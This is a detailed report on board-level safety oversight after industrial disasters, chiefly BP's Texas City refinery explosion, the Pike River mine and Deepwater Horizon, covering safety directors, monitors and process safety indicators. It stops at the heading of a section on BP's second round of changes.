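# Independent safety directors on corporate boards after industrial disasters, and what they imply for AI developers

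## What a safety director on a board is meant to do

A designated safety director is a board member whom the company chose for safety expertise or whom the board has asked to lead on safety. Investigators, courts, shareholders and legislators have asked for such directors, or for board safety committees, after disasters in oil refining, coal mining, gas supply and aviation. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also has a board safety committee. Researchers have hardly studied whether a safety expert on the board makes a company safer. *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety* (Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 49 publications and found none that could show how, or by how much, a board's activities change workers' health and safety. That leaves the histories of particular companies, and reasoning about what a director would have to do to change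 how people at a plant work.

### What a board controls

Shareholders elect the board to oversee the company. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it sets top executives' pay. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also lists reviewing strategy and annual budgets and overseeing major capital spending among a board's key functions. The board does not run the company itself. At BP in the mid-2000s, the directors delegated all executive authority to the group chief executive, who passed it down to the managers of individual refineries.

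Some directors are also managers of the company. The rest are non-executive directors, and those with no other material tie to the company also count as independent. Because they are independent, these directors know mostly what managers show them. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US secretary of state James A. Baker III, examined BP after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The panel found that BP's directors had been monitoring safety from information that management presented to them. Managers combined the figures as they passed them upward, so the formal reports that reached the head of the refining and marketing business did not separate one refinery from another.

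Directors who neglect their oversight can face a derivative suit, a lawsuit that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company. A settlement can also require changes to the board, such as adding a safety director.

### Four arrangements with similar names

The designated safety director has one vote, like every other director. In *Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives*, written for offshore oil companies, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) recommends two versions of the role. At least one director should have the education and experience to gather and assess information about major accident risks, and the board should have a "champion" who raises the subject at every meeting. These can be different people, in which case the champion may lack the expertise and the expert may lack the mandate. In the literature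 that Ebbevi and colleagues reviewed, some writers think a named director signals that safety matters, while others warn that the person becomes a scapegoat or starts a power struggle with colleagues. The OECD's *Corporate governance for process safety* encourages every director of a hazardous business to test their own knowledge.

A board safety committee is a small group of directors who oversee safety and report to the full board. BP had a committee of outside directors with this task before the Texas City refinery explosion, so having one is little evidence that a company is safe. One study found that 90% of committee members were convinced their committees strongly improved health and safety, but it found no conclusive evidence that they did.

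An independent monitor is an outsider with no vote on the board. The Baker Panel recommended that BP's board engage one for at least five years to report annually on the company's progress. A monitor can inspect a refinery directly instead of relying on management's summary, but can only report the findings.

A safety executive is a manager with staff, data and sometimes the power to stop work. Bob Malone, whom BP made chairman of its American company in 2006, told the panel that he held the "ultimate veto" on safety and operations in the United States. A non-executive director acting alone has no comparable power. But Malone reported to the group chief executive. A safety executive who reports to the board can tell the directors bad news even when the chief executive would rather not hear it.

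### Process safety and personal safety

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases in hazardous plants, while personal safety means preventing injuries such as falls and vehicle accidents. Personal safety relies heavily on gloves, machine guards and training. Process safety depends on how equipment is designed, inspected and repaired, on working alarms, and on how well operators understand the whole system.

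A hypothetical refinery has 1,000 workers who together work two million hours a year. American companies usually express injuries per 200,000 hours, so 20 injuries in a year give a rate of 2.0. Managers run a campaign on ladders, gloves and driving, and injuries fall to 10 a year, which halves the rate. Over the same period, they postpone inspections to keep production up, and the share of pressure vessels and relief valves overdue for a check rises from 2% to 15%. An explosion is now more likely, but the injury rate doesn't reflect this because a corroding pipe injures nobody until it bursts.

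BP made roughly this mistake. According to the Baker Panel, the company had improved personal safety and took its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The panel thought both kinds of accident usually result from faulty management systems, but that a good system for one does not guarantee a good system for the other.

### Indicators and event tiers

Lagging indicators count what has already gone wrong, such as injuries or leaks. Leading indicators measure how well the safeguards are working. One example is the share of overdue inspections in the imaginary refinery. Leading indicators can worsen before anybody gets hurt, but good results don't guarantee safety, since equipment can fail the day after it passes a check.

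Before Texas City, the oil industry had accepted lagging measures for personal safety but not for process safety. In March 2007 the CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union develop a standard (Keim, 2012, *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion*). The resulting standard sorts events and indicators into four tiers. The two most serious kinds of event appear below, simplified from *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), published by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. An event qualifies if the process played a direct part and any one of the listed consequences followed.

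| Consequence | Tier 1 event | Tier 2 event |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | A worker's death or an injury with days off work; a member of the public's death or hospital admission | A recordable injury to a worker |
| Fire or explosion | Direct cost of $100,000 or more | Direct cost from $2,500 up to $100,000 |
| Release within any one hour | Above a set quantity, which depends on the chemical | A smaller quantity, within a set range |
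| Effect on neighbours | Officials order an evacuation, or tell people to stay indoors | No equivalent |

API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021) sorts process safety indicators into four tiers. An injury counts in Tiers 1 and 2 only if a release from the process caused it, so a worker who falls off a ladder beside a reactor and misses a week of work is not counted unless a chemical release caused the fall. Tier 3 covers near misses and other challenges to the safety systems, and Tier 4 covers the everyday discipline of operating and maintaining the plant. The standard treats Tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for public reporting and Tiers 3 and 4 as internal tools for individual facilities. Most of the early warnings are in Tiers 3 and 4, so a director who wants to see them has to ask for data that might otherwise never leave the plant.

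Even the public counts take expertise to interpret. In 2021 the industry revised its definitions and moved outdoor spills of strong acids from Tier 1 to Tier 2. CCPS noted that reported events might fall even if the amount of acid released did not. A director who did not know this could credit management for a drop caused only by the new definitions.

### From the boardroom to the plant

Several steps must happen before a director's expertise leads to a repair, and the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand shows how most of them can fail. An explosion there on 19 November 2010 killed 29 men. The company's board had a health, safety and environment committee of two directors, led by the board's chairman, John Dow.

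A safety director first has to understand the figures the board receives. Pike River's monthly board papers included a safety report made up mainly of injury rates and time lost through accidents, and Dow was comfortable with it. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy (2012) judged such figures of little use for assessing the risk of a catastrophe. None of the directors appears to have had experience of underground coal mining. A safety director needs expertise in the hazards that could cause a catastrophe, because someone who had spent a career reducing falls and vehicle accidents might have been just as comfortable with the report.

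Asking for missing data is harder, because the director must know or suspect that it exists. In a 2010 report, a specialist working for the mine's insurers rated a methane explosion as "possible". Dow had not read the report, and nobody briefed the board on it. A consultant who audited the mine's legal compliance found serious problems in critical safety systems, but Dow did not ask for his reports. He thought managers could raise any worries with him at company dinners or barbecues. Methane can explode when it makes up 5 to 15% of the air. According to the NZ Herald, the mine's staff filed 21 reports of methane at explosive levels in the last 48 days before the disaster. The journalist Lauren Barrett reported that Dow told the inquiry he had not known the gas often passed 5%.

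Dow also told the Royal Commission that governance and management were as separate as church and state. The Commission rejected the comparison because managers act under authority the board has delegated to them and must answer to it continuously. Dow's view of the job seems to matter more than any gap in his training. A mining engineer with the same view would probably not have asked for the reports either.

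The safety director then has to get safety onto the agenda and keep it there until someone makes a decision. Pike River's committee was due to meet every six months, but it had not met separately for 13 months when the mine exploded. Dow explained that the whole board had begun to take more interest in safety. The directors came closest to questioning management about systems such as gas monitoring and ventilation at a board meeting four days before the explosion. The CSB recommends monthly briefings and quarterly reviews to prevent such lapses. But regular meetings do not ensure that directors follow through. The committee had recommended outside audits of the mine's safety systems, but gave way when senior managers wanted to wait until the systems were established.

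A safety director starts to cost colleagues money when contesting a budget cut. The director has one vote, and the cut may be hard to see because accounts seldom label it as a cut to safety. BP's refinery managers were responsible for their own profit and loss and had wide discretion, so a manager could put off maintenance to protect the year's results without any director hearing of it. The Baker Panel could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money, but it did find that the company had not always provided enough resources for process safety.

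Pay can influence employees too far down the company for a board to observe. In BP's refineries, safety typically determined 30% of the annual bonus and business performance 40%. For a refinery manager with a target bonus of 40% of base pay, that makes safety worth 12% of base pay and business results 16%. These sums are large enough to matter, but their effect depends on what the safety share measures. If it measures injury rates, it rewards personal safety and may do nothing for process safety. It may not improve personal safety either, because people whose bonus depends on a low injury count have a reason not to report injuries. *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), a Lloyd's Register Foundation review of 80 studies, found mixed evidence on financial incentives, with under-reporting among the possible side effects.

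A safety director's last resort is to get an activity stopped. World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that mining at Pike River "should have stopped until the risks could be properly managed". A director cannot give that order alone and needs a majority of the board, a chief executive who will listen, or a committee to which the board has already given the power. That support can be hard to get because stopping has a certain and immediate cost, while the accident is only a possibility, and the other directors have usually been watching the production targets.

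### What would count as changed conduct

A company can appoint a safety director, set up a committee and publish a policy without changing how it runs the plant. The most direct evidence of change would be a decision that changed because a director intervened, such as a postponed start-up or a restored maintenance budget. Board minutes might record this, but outsiders rarely see minutes unless a court or an inquiry obtains them.

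Spending is easier to trace but harder to interpret, because a company that has just had an explosion will spend heavily on repairs and on satisfying regulators whoever sits on its board. Corrected hazards are better evidence. The OECD advises senior leaders to check that staff promptly complete the corrective actions that follow audits and accident investigations, and the Baker Panel found that auditors at BP's refineries repeatedly reported the same faults. If the backlog of corrective actions shrinks after a safety director arrives, and stays small when profits fall, the company has probably changed how it manages safety.

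Avoided accidents are the most important result, but major accidents are so rare that a badly run plant can go years without one. Tier 1 and Tier 2 event counts are the nearest substitute, provided their definitions have not changed. Even a lasting fall in those counts would not prove that the director caused it. BP had reorganised its management and committed new money and staff to its American refineries before the Baker Panel published its report, so nobody could credit a later improvement to the board alone.

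## The Texas City explosion and the two sets of recommendations to BP's board

BP's refinery at Texas City, about 30 miles southeast of Houston, was the company's largest. BP had acquired it in 1999 through a merger with the American oil company Amoco. On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. According to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the agency's final report on the accident, they pumped flammable liquid into the 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge measured only part of the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. the control room display showed about 8 feet of liquid when the actual level was 158 feet, and a backup alarm failed to sound.

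The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the rising pressure opened the relief valves. The valves emptied into a drum with a tall stack open to the air, a 1950s design with no flare to burn off what escaped. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited at 1:20 p.m. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed only 121 feet from the drum. It injured another 180 people, and 43,000 had to stay indoors.

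Three workers had died at the refinery in 2004. In a business plan dated 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, refinery managers warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

### How the Baker Panel came about

On 17 August 2005, before finishing its investigation, the CSB (2005) issued the first urgent recommendation in its eight-year history. It asked BP's board to commission an independent panel on safety at all five of BP's American refineries. Texas City had had a hydrogen fire in July and a gas release in August, and BP had acquired four of the five refineries through mergers. One of the agency's models was the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the piece of foam that struck the wing. The agency wanted the panel to have an outside chairman, employee representatives,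 and experts from fields such as aviation, nuclear energy and the submarine navy.

BP agreed the same day. Its chief executive, John Browne, appointed the panel in October, according to a later BP statement to investors. BP therefore chose its own reviewers and paid for their work, though it consulted its main union, the United Steelworkers, on the choice. On 21 October the CSB voted that BP's plans would satisfy the urgent recommendation if the company carried them out faithfully.

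Besides Baker, the eleven members included the union's national monitor of refinery safety, a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, an MIT professor of system safety, and a former member of the CSB. They reported in January 2007, and *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* called their work thorough, independent and credible. The findings were unwelcome to BP, which supports that assessment.

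### What the panel did, and the limits on it

The Baker Panel toured every refinery and held a public meeting near each one. Its members and staff interviewed more than 700 people, roughly half of them hourly workers. Neither BP's lawyers nor union representatives sat in on the hourly workers' interviews, but BP's lawyers did attend the interviews with corporate managers. The managers may have spoken more guardedly as a result, although the panel was satisfied with their candour.

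Technical consultants checked whether staff followed the company's written safety systems. Teams of five or six spent two weeks on site at Carson and Cherry Point on the west coast, Toledo in Ohio and Whiting in Indiana. They took samples and did not try to list every fault. At Whiting they found one hazard they judged imminent.

The panel also surveyed the workforce. The table shows the percentage of operators (the people who run the process equipment) who disagreed or tended to disagree with three statements.

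| Statement | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refinery's culture encourages people to raise process safety concerns | 8 | 1 | 23 | 30 | 9 |
| After an incident, management cares more about correcting hazards than about blame or discipline | 16 | 7 | 46 | 50 | 25 |
| I can challenge refinery management on process safety without fear of negative consequences | 21 | 14 | 43 | 52 | 16 |

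Operators at Toledo were about seven times as likely as those at Cherry Point to doubt management's motives after an incident. Directors who read combined figures for all refineries could not have seen a gap like that. BP ran a confidential telephone line for complaints, but in 2005 its American refinery workers used it to raise only two process safety concerns. Most of the hourly workers the panel interviewed had never heard of it.

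The panel found that BP had no senior person in charge of process safety for its refining business. The company employed many specialists, but spread them across so many departments that the panel called them "weak process safety voices". Three executives appeared to make some of the most important decisions about the American refineries. They were also responsible for budgets and production, so nobody in those discussions focused solely on process safety. The panel recommended that BP appoint a full-time process safety leader as a manager within the refining organisation.

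Two limits reduce how far the panel's view of the board can be relied on. Its charter required it not to "seek to affix blame" and to leave the causes of the explosion to the CSB. The panel also never met BP's directors. It heard a presentation from the company secretary, questioned managers about the board, and read parts of some minutes and seven years of annual safety reports to a board committee.

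### What BP's directors had been told

The Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee monitored safety on the board's behalf. Managers sent it annual reports that contained a good deal about process safety. In 2000 BP had three serious incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, and managers named process safety as one of the company's three key risks that year. In the report for 2001 they wrote that a failure of process equipment "remains a high risk issue for the company". They responded to these risks with new company standards, but the refineries applied them unevenly. In the report for 2004 managers noted no material improvement in a "widespread tolerance of non-compliance" with basic safety rules.

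The directors had much less information about whether the new standards were working. In the report for 2002, managers promised that the company's central safety staff would track overdue inspections and leaks from equipment, but neither figure appeared in the later reports. The report for 2003 cited a fall in major incidents from 63 to 37, but the Baker Panel objected that process accidents are too infrequent for a one-year change to mean much. Over the same period, leaks at Toledo and overdue inspections at Whiting were increasing.

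Injury figures kept improving, and managers kept reporting them as a sign of overall safety. Even in the report for 2005, they wrote that BP's performance, excluding Texas City, was consistent with its "historical improvement trend". By excluding the year's worst accident, they left out the best evidence that injury figures were the wrong measure of overall safety.

The CSB and the Baker Panel appear to differ on what the board was told about Texas City. The CSB found that safety reports to executives and directors had left out three major accidents at the refinery. Yet the Baker Panel quotes the committee's report for 2003, which mentions a Texas City fire in early 2004 and attributes it to failings in process safety. The two bodies may have been describing different documents. In a speech on 19 March 2007, Merritt said that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond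 to" audits and risk information, according to Claims Journal (2007).

The panel itself criticized the board mildly, finding that it "has not ensured, as a best practice" that managers put an effective process safety system in place. The panel said it was judging the directors against a standard of excellence and did not believe they had broken any legal duty.

### Two findings on cost cutting

The panel and the CSB differed most over money. The panel left open whether BP had deliberately withheld safety funding, but it described the staff the company had lost. After the Amoco merger, BP eliminated several thousand American jobs, many of them in refining. It also outsourced much of its refining technology work and lost several hundred engineers as a result. Because no accident followed quickly, BP apparently assumed that the refineries still had the people they needed.

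The CSB stated outright that cost cutting, a failure to invest and pressure for production from BP's top executives had impaired process safety at Texas City. It had a trail of decisions to support this:

- BP told the refinery to cut costs by 25% in 1999.
- The refinery's central training department shrank from 28 people to eight.
- In 2002, engineers proposed connecting the stack that later caused the disaster to a flare, but BP chose a cheaper option.
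- For 2005, executives ordered a 25% cut in capital spending, even though three workers had died the year before. The refinery's head won back less than half of it.

BP's own analysts had written in 2002 that the refinery's problems with equipment were "clearly linked" to a decade of reduced maintenance spending.

These findings are compatible. The panel examined BP's intentions at five refineries, under a charter that ruled out assigning blame, while the CSB examined the effects of spending decisions at one refinery. A company can underfund a plant's maintenance without anyone intending to make the plant dangerous. The effects matter more for designing a board, because a director who waits for proof of bad intent will rarely find a reason to challenge a budget.

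It is less clear how much of this was the board's doing. In its formal list of root causes, the CSB said that senior executives had failed to provide enough resources and that the board had failed to oversee safety. Merritt was blunter in public, calling the explosion "the inevitable result of a series of actions" by BP's executives and its corporate board (Oil & Gas Journal, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

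### The panel asks for a monitor

The CSB and the panel recommended different things to BP's board, but their recommendations are easy to confuse because they were published nine weeks apart and the CSB had prompted the panel's creation.

The Baker Panel published ten recommendations on 16 January 2007. Under the ninth, BP's directors were to check for themselves how managers carried out the panel's advice and how well the American refineries performed on process safety. BP was to give the independent monitor, engaged for at least five years, access to experts in process safety, corporate culture and refining. The board had to find a way to protect the monitor's independence and publish each of the monitor's annual reports. BP was also to publish its own process safety results at least once a year, as prominently as it already published those on personal safety and the environment.

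This advice reflects what the panel thought had gone wrong after Grangemouth. British investigators had identified many of the weaknesses that reappeared at Texas City, including a reliance on injury rates and a maintenance backlog. BP responded with new standards, but nobody died at Grangemouth, and the panel believed the company turned to other concerns as outside scrutiny faded. A monitor with a five-year mandate would maintain some of that scrutiny.

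The panel did not ask BP to appoint a director with safety expertise, although it came close twice. In its findings, it offered BP's board seven principles as possible guidelines, adapted from a 2006 report written for Britain's safety regulator. Under these, every director should understand the main process safety issues, and at least one should have the extra role of "overseeing and challenging" how the company governs them. BP could have given that role to an existing director. In its commentary on the ninth recommendation, the panel said the board "may determine that it needs additional process safety resources and/or expertise", which left the directors free to hire an adviser or to decide that they needed nothing.

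Elsewhere the panel asked BP to make sure that executives, refining managers, supervisors, workers and contractors had enough process safety knowledge, but it did not mention directors. The panel seems to have thought that the board mainly lacked reliable information, and that better indicators and an outside monitor could supply it.

### The CSB asks for a director

The CSB published its final report on 20 March 2007, with three new recommendations to BP's board. The first, R11, was to appoint an additional non-executive director with "specific professional expertise and experience in refinery operations and process safety" and put this person on the Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee. The other two were to ensure that executives set up a system for reporting incidents without fear of retaliation, and that they used leading and lagging indicators.

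The agency began its argument for R11 by noting that BP had left process safety largely to its business units, and that neither executives nor directors effectively oversaw the risk of a major accident. British guidance already recommended that boards review their control of risks every year and name one member as health and safety director. BP's board had a committee to oversee safety, but none of its members had a background in refinery operations or process safety, and none was designated to lead on health and safety.

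R11 addresses those two gaps unequally, specifying the new director's background precisely but giving that person no duties beyond a seat on the committee. The CSB had complained that no director was responsible for checking BP's programmes for preventing major accidents, but BP could have complied fully with R11 without making anyone responsible. The principle the panel borrowed assigns a role but requires no special background. A board that adopted both would have had a director with the relevant expertise and an assigned role.

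The new member's job would have depended on which of Merritt's two possibilities was true. If the directors never received the warnings, the new member would have had to know what to ask for. A former refinery manager could have noticed that the promised figures on overdue inspections and leaks had disappeared from the committee's reports. If the directors did receive the warnings, the new member would have had to persuade them that another company standard would not fix problems that came back every year. Refinery experience would help with both tasks, but persuading the other directors depends at least as much on the new member's standing with them.

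Some of what went wrong was outside any director's control. Before 2005, flammable material had escaped from the same drum and stack in eight incidents. Staff never recorded three of them in any company database, and they investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In March 2005, managers signed a work order acknowledging that the tower's level gauge needed repair, then put the repair off until after the start-up. An expert on the board in London would not have heard about the gauge. At most, such a director could have insisted, years earlier, on investment and on a reporting system that workers trusted.

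In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the release that accompanied its report, the CSB urged the boards of oil and chemical companies, not only BP's, to "examine every detail of their process safety programs". Few non-executive directors have the time or the training for that, which is an argument for having at least one who does.

### How the CSB closed the recommendation

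BP did not at first commit to adopting the CSB's recommendations. Its American refining company promised them "full and careful consideration", according to EHS Today's *BP, OSHA Respond to Texas City Report* (2007). The CSB can't compel a company to adopt its recommendations, but it tracks each one and votes on whether the response is good enough.

That vote came on 25 May 2016, more than nine years later. The agency closed R11 as an "Acceptable Alternative Action", which means it judged that BP had met R11's purpose without doing exactly what R11 asked. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* lists three measures that BP offered. The board's committee, by then the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee, regularly reviewed leading and lagging indicators with senior managers. The board had added several directors with backgrounds "related to the effective oversight of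 process safety" in refining and BP's other businesses. An independent expert in refinery process safety was advising the committee.

BP's arrangement was looser than the one R11 called for. The CSB had wanted a voting committee member with professional experience of both refineries and process safety. BP appointed several directors whose backgrounds the CSB described only in general terms, and the refinery specialist the agency singled out was an adviser without a vote. That role is closer to the monitor the Baker Panel had proposed than to the director the CSB had asked for. The summary does not name the new directors or say which of them joined the committee, so it is unclear from the summary whether any of them would have met the original test.

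There is still a reasonable case for the agency's decision, because several directors who understand major hazards may be harder to ignore than one, and an adviser who visits refineries can learn things that a director attending meetings cannot. But the CSB judged BP's arrangements from measures that BP itself had submitted, and concluded only that the intent of R11 "appears to have been met". Its stated reasons for closing R11 concern who sat on the board and what they reviewed. They include no figures on leaks, overdue inspections or accidents, and no example of a decision that a new director had changed.

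In a 2025 digest for the accident's twentieth anniversary, the CSB counted 25 of its 26 Texas City recommendations as successfully closed, including R11. The one still open was addressed to the federal workplace safety regulator.

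## BP after 2007: the independent expert, the Deepwater Horizon and the safety record

BP acted faster on the Baker Panel's request for a monitor than on the CSB's request for a director. On 8 May 2007, less than four months after the panel published its report, BP (2007) announced that L. Duane Wilson would monitor its progress for at least five years. BP still had no director with the background the CSB wanted in April 2010, when 11 people died on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico.

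### An expert for five refineries

Wilson was a chemical engineer who joined the American oil company Conoco in 1962 and retired 40 years later as a vice president of its successor, ConocoPhillips. He had managed process engineering and later led research and engineering. He had also sat on the Baker Panel, so he knew what its ten recommendations meant, and BP's managers would have struggled to convince him that a new policy document amounted to compliance. But he was judging BP against recommendations he had helped write, so he was unlikely to discover that they had left something out.

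The panel had examined BP's five American refineries, and Wilson's job was to monitor BP's progress on the panel's recommendations there. Neither the panel's advice nor Wilson's job covered drilling. According to BP's annual report for 2010, he was the main outside source of information for the board's safety committee that year. For information on wells and offshore platforms, the committee relied largely on BP's own staff.

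BP had reconstituted that committee in 2006 as the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee, and Wilson reported to its chairman. The new committee was more active than its predecessor appears to have been. Safety and operational risk took up 51% of its agenda in 2009. Members visited Texas City in September 2007 and March 2010, and the chairman made a separate trip in between. The chief executive and the head of safety attended every regular meeting in 2010, and the members also met four times that year without any managers present.

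The directors also received better figures. After hiring Wilson, BP started a quarterly report for senior executives and the board, known inside the company as the Orange Book. BP told the CSB that its quarterly figures included leaks, fires, spills, and overdue inspections and tests. This apparently fixed one of the faults that the Baker Panel described, because managers had promised the old committee figures on overdue inspections in 2002 and then failed to supply them. The CSB closed its recommendation on indicators as fulfilled in January 2013.

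### What Wilson and the regulator found

Wilson visited each refinery and published a report every year. In the third, published in March 2010, he concluded that BP had made significant improvements in response to all ten recommendations but that much work remained. That month, the safety committee and four other directors visited Texas City. BP told its shareholders that the directors' observations were consistent with Wilson's reports.

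Federal inspectors had judged the same refinery much more harshly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, had fined BP more than $21 million after the 2005 explosion. In the settlement, BP promised to commission an independent audit of process safety at Texas City and to carry out all of the auditor's feasible recommendations by 22 September 2009. OSHA inspected the refinery from May to October of that year and then proposed a further $87.43 million in penalties for 709 alleged failures. The breakdown below comes from OSHA's *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection*.

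| Alleged failure | Instances | Type | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applying an industry standard for automatic safety controls | 242 | Breach of the 2005 settlement | $50.82 million |
| Not carrying out studies of pressure relief devices | 28 | Breach of the 2005 settlement | $5.88 million |
| Deficient pressure relief devices | 411 | New violation | $28.77 million |
| Procedures without operating limits | 28 | New violation | $1.96 million |

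The automatic controls are sensors and switches that shut equipment down when a reading becomes dangerous. Relief devices let fluid out of a vessel before the pressure can burst it. In the 2005 accident, nothing stopped the tower from overfilling, and the relief valves emptied into an unsafe drum. OSHA classed all 439 new violations as willful, meaning it accused BP of intentional disregard for the law or plain indifference to employees' safety.

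These citations were allegations, and BP contested them. The totals overstate how many different problems there were, because OSHA counted each relief device separately. In August 2010, BP agreed to pay $50.6 million to settle the 270 citations that concerned its earlier promises. The settlement did not cover the other 439. BP says that it finished the agreed work on schedule in March 2012 and that outside experts verified it.

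People had also continued to die at Texas City. OSHA listed four fatal accidents between the 2005 explosion and its 2009 inspection, three of them after Wilson started work. A lift crushed one contractor against a pipe rack, another was electrocuted while working on a light, and a front-end loader pinned a third to the ground. These were personal safety accidents. The fourth, in January 2008, was a process safety failure in which the top of a pressure vessel blew off and killed a BP supervisor, in a unit across the road from the site of the 2005 explosion.

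Wilson and OSHA could both have been right. Wilson judged whether BP was making progress on ten broad recommendations at five refineries, while OSHA checked specific equipment at one refinery against a deadline. A company can improve its training, reporting and management structure and still have hundreds of relief devices that fall short. A director who read only that BP had improved on all ten recommendations would not have learned about those devices. Legal counsel did brief the committee's chairman on the OSHA citations. That was a sensible way to learn about the company's liability, but a lawyer is poorly placed to explain which of the 411 devices could kill somebody.

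On 30 October 2009, less than six months before the Gulf blowout, CSB chairman John Bresland (2009) called the citations a strong sign that BP "has yet to achieve an effective safety culture" for process safety. In particular, he noted that BP had not adopted the recommendation to appoint a refinery expert to its board, which would put such expertise "at the highest level of decision-making".

### The blowout and what the committee knew about drilling

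The Deepwater Horizon was a rig that BP had hired from the drilling contractor Transocean. On 20 April 2010 its crew was sealing BP's Macondo well, about 50 miles off the coast of Louisiana, so that BP could produce oil from it later. They lost control of the well, and oil and gas rushed up to the rig and ignited, killing 11 workers and seriously injuring 17. The rig sank. Estimates of the spill in the CSB's overview, *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), range from 3.2 million to about 5 million barrels.

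A month later, President Barack Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to establish the causes and recommend reforms. BP's response to the commission's findings, quoted in ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*, stressed that the accident had multiple causes involving multiple companies. That was fair about the rig, where BP's staff and Transocean's crew worked side by side, but BP alone was responsible for its board. Congress asked the CSB to examine BP's culture and decision-making because the agency already knew the company from Texas City. The CSB's findings about the board are in the third volume of its investigation, *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

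The CSB found that none of the independent directors on the safety committee had a professional background in offshore drilling. No independent director on the board had a background in refinery operations and process safety. The committee therefore had to rely on BP's employees to point out gaps in the information those employees supplied.

The Orange Book had large gaps. It combined figures for exploration and production worldwide and set no targets, so directors couldn't compare the results with what BP had expected. It also gave them no information about the physical barriers that keep a well under control. Managers in the Gulf had their own, more detailed report, the Maroon Book. Some of its entries for 2009 appear below.

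| Indicator for BP's Gulf of Mexico operations, 2009 | Result |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 |
| Incidents with the potential to be serious | 11, of which 1 concerned process safety |
| Leaks from equipment in BP's own operations | 26 |
| Overdue actions from safety audits | 0 |
| Overdue inspections and tests | No figure |
| Assessments of major accident risk completed | No figure |
| Actions completed after those assessments | No figure |

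A manager skimming this list would have seen no deaths and no overdue audit actions. The three lines left blank were those that might have given early warning of a disaster. The Maroon Book also left out well kicks, which are unplanned flows of fluid from the rock into a well. Several of the Transocean rigs working for BP had experienced kicks, which can become blowouts if the crew fails to control them.

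BP's main response to Texas City was a new Operating Management System, a set of company-wide rules for finding and reducing hazards. It announced the system in 2006 and began a large rollout in 2008. In the annual report for 2009, chief executive Tony Hayward wrote that 47 of BP's 54 exploration and production sites had completed the change. The department that drilled wells in the Gulf was only starting, though directors who read the report could reasonably have assumed that the Gulf was almost finished. The CSB found no evidence that anyone had gone back and applied the new rules to Macondo.

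The well's planners instead used a method dating from 2001, which BP had designed to make drilling more efficient. It defined risks as uncertain events that might affect the "delivery of well objectives". In January 2010, a draft internal plan warned that risk registers made this way often left out major accidents. Staff completed the Macondo register later that month without fixing the problem.

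In the register, planners rated the cost of losing control of the well as "medium", at $1 million to $3 million. They seem to have been thinking of a damaged or abandoned section of well, since they had direct experience of such losses, and not of a blowout. The method required extra precautions for a medium risk only where the savings would justify the expense, so the planners proposed none. BP later agreed to an $18.7 billion settlement with the US government, more than 6,000 times the top of the planners' range.

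Managers' personal targets also emphasized cost and production. A former vice president for drilling testified that he faced "incredible pressure" to reduce costs in 2008 and 2009, while BP was also raising his production targets. The vice president in charge when the well blew out told the CSB that his performance contract included cost goals but none for process safety. Spending cuts had also damaged the Texas City refinery, and the board had read two long reports on it.

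### A failure of oversight or of its reach

The more generous reading is that BP's new oversight worked in the refineries and the board's mistake was to stop there. The refineries had an outside expert, regular visits from directors and, by the end of 2009, the new management system at every site BP operated. Drilling had no comparable expert, and its new rules came too late for Macondo. If the board had hired someone like Wilson for its wells, that person would have needed neither luck nor inside knowledge to visit the Gulf, notice that three of the most useful indicators were blank, and ask which wells still relied on the 2001 method.

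Texas City is the obvious problem for this reading. The whole effort had started with that refinery, and the directors had visited it more than once. Yet OSHA alleged that BP had failed to make 270 of the corrections it had promised, on a subject as basic as automatic shutdowns. The CSB wrote that "little changed in BP's management of Texas City". That seems too strong, since the CSB based it on OSHA's list of violations, and Wilson had seen real improvements. Still, it is hard to say that the oversight worked when so much remained undone after four years.

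The Baker Panel's charter confined it to five refineries, but BP's directors were free to give Wilson a wider remit or hire a second expert. They also had a precedent in the 2000 accidents at Grangemouth, whose lessons BP had not applied at Texas City. Ten years after Grangemouth, BP was failing to apply the lessons of the Texas City refinery to its wells.

On balance, the oversight's limited reach explains more about Macondo and its weakness explains more about Texas City, but the directors were responsible for both shortcomings.

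The CSB called it only "a legitimate question" whether the director it requested in 2007 would have made a difference. It had asked for a refinery specialist, who might have known little about deep-water wells. Some of the knowledge carries over, because anyone trained in process safety would want to know about overdue inspections and failing barriers, whether at a refinery or on a rig. Such a director would have had a reasonable chance of discovering that the Orange Book was inadequate, but a much smaller chance of preventing the blowout, because that also depended on what a few people on the rig decided that evening.

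### BP's second round of changes

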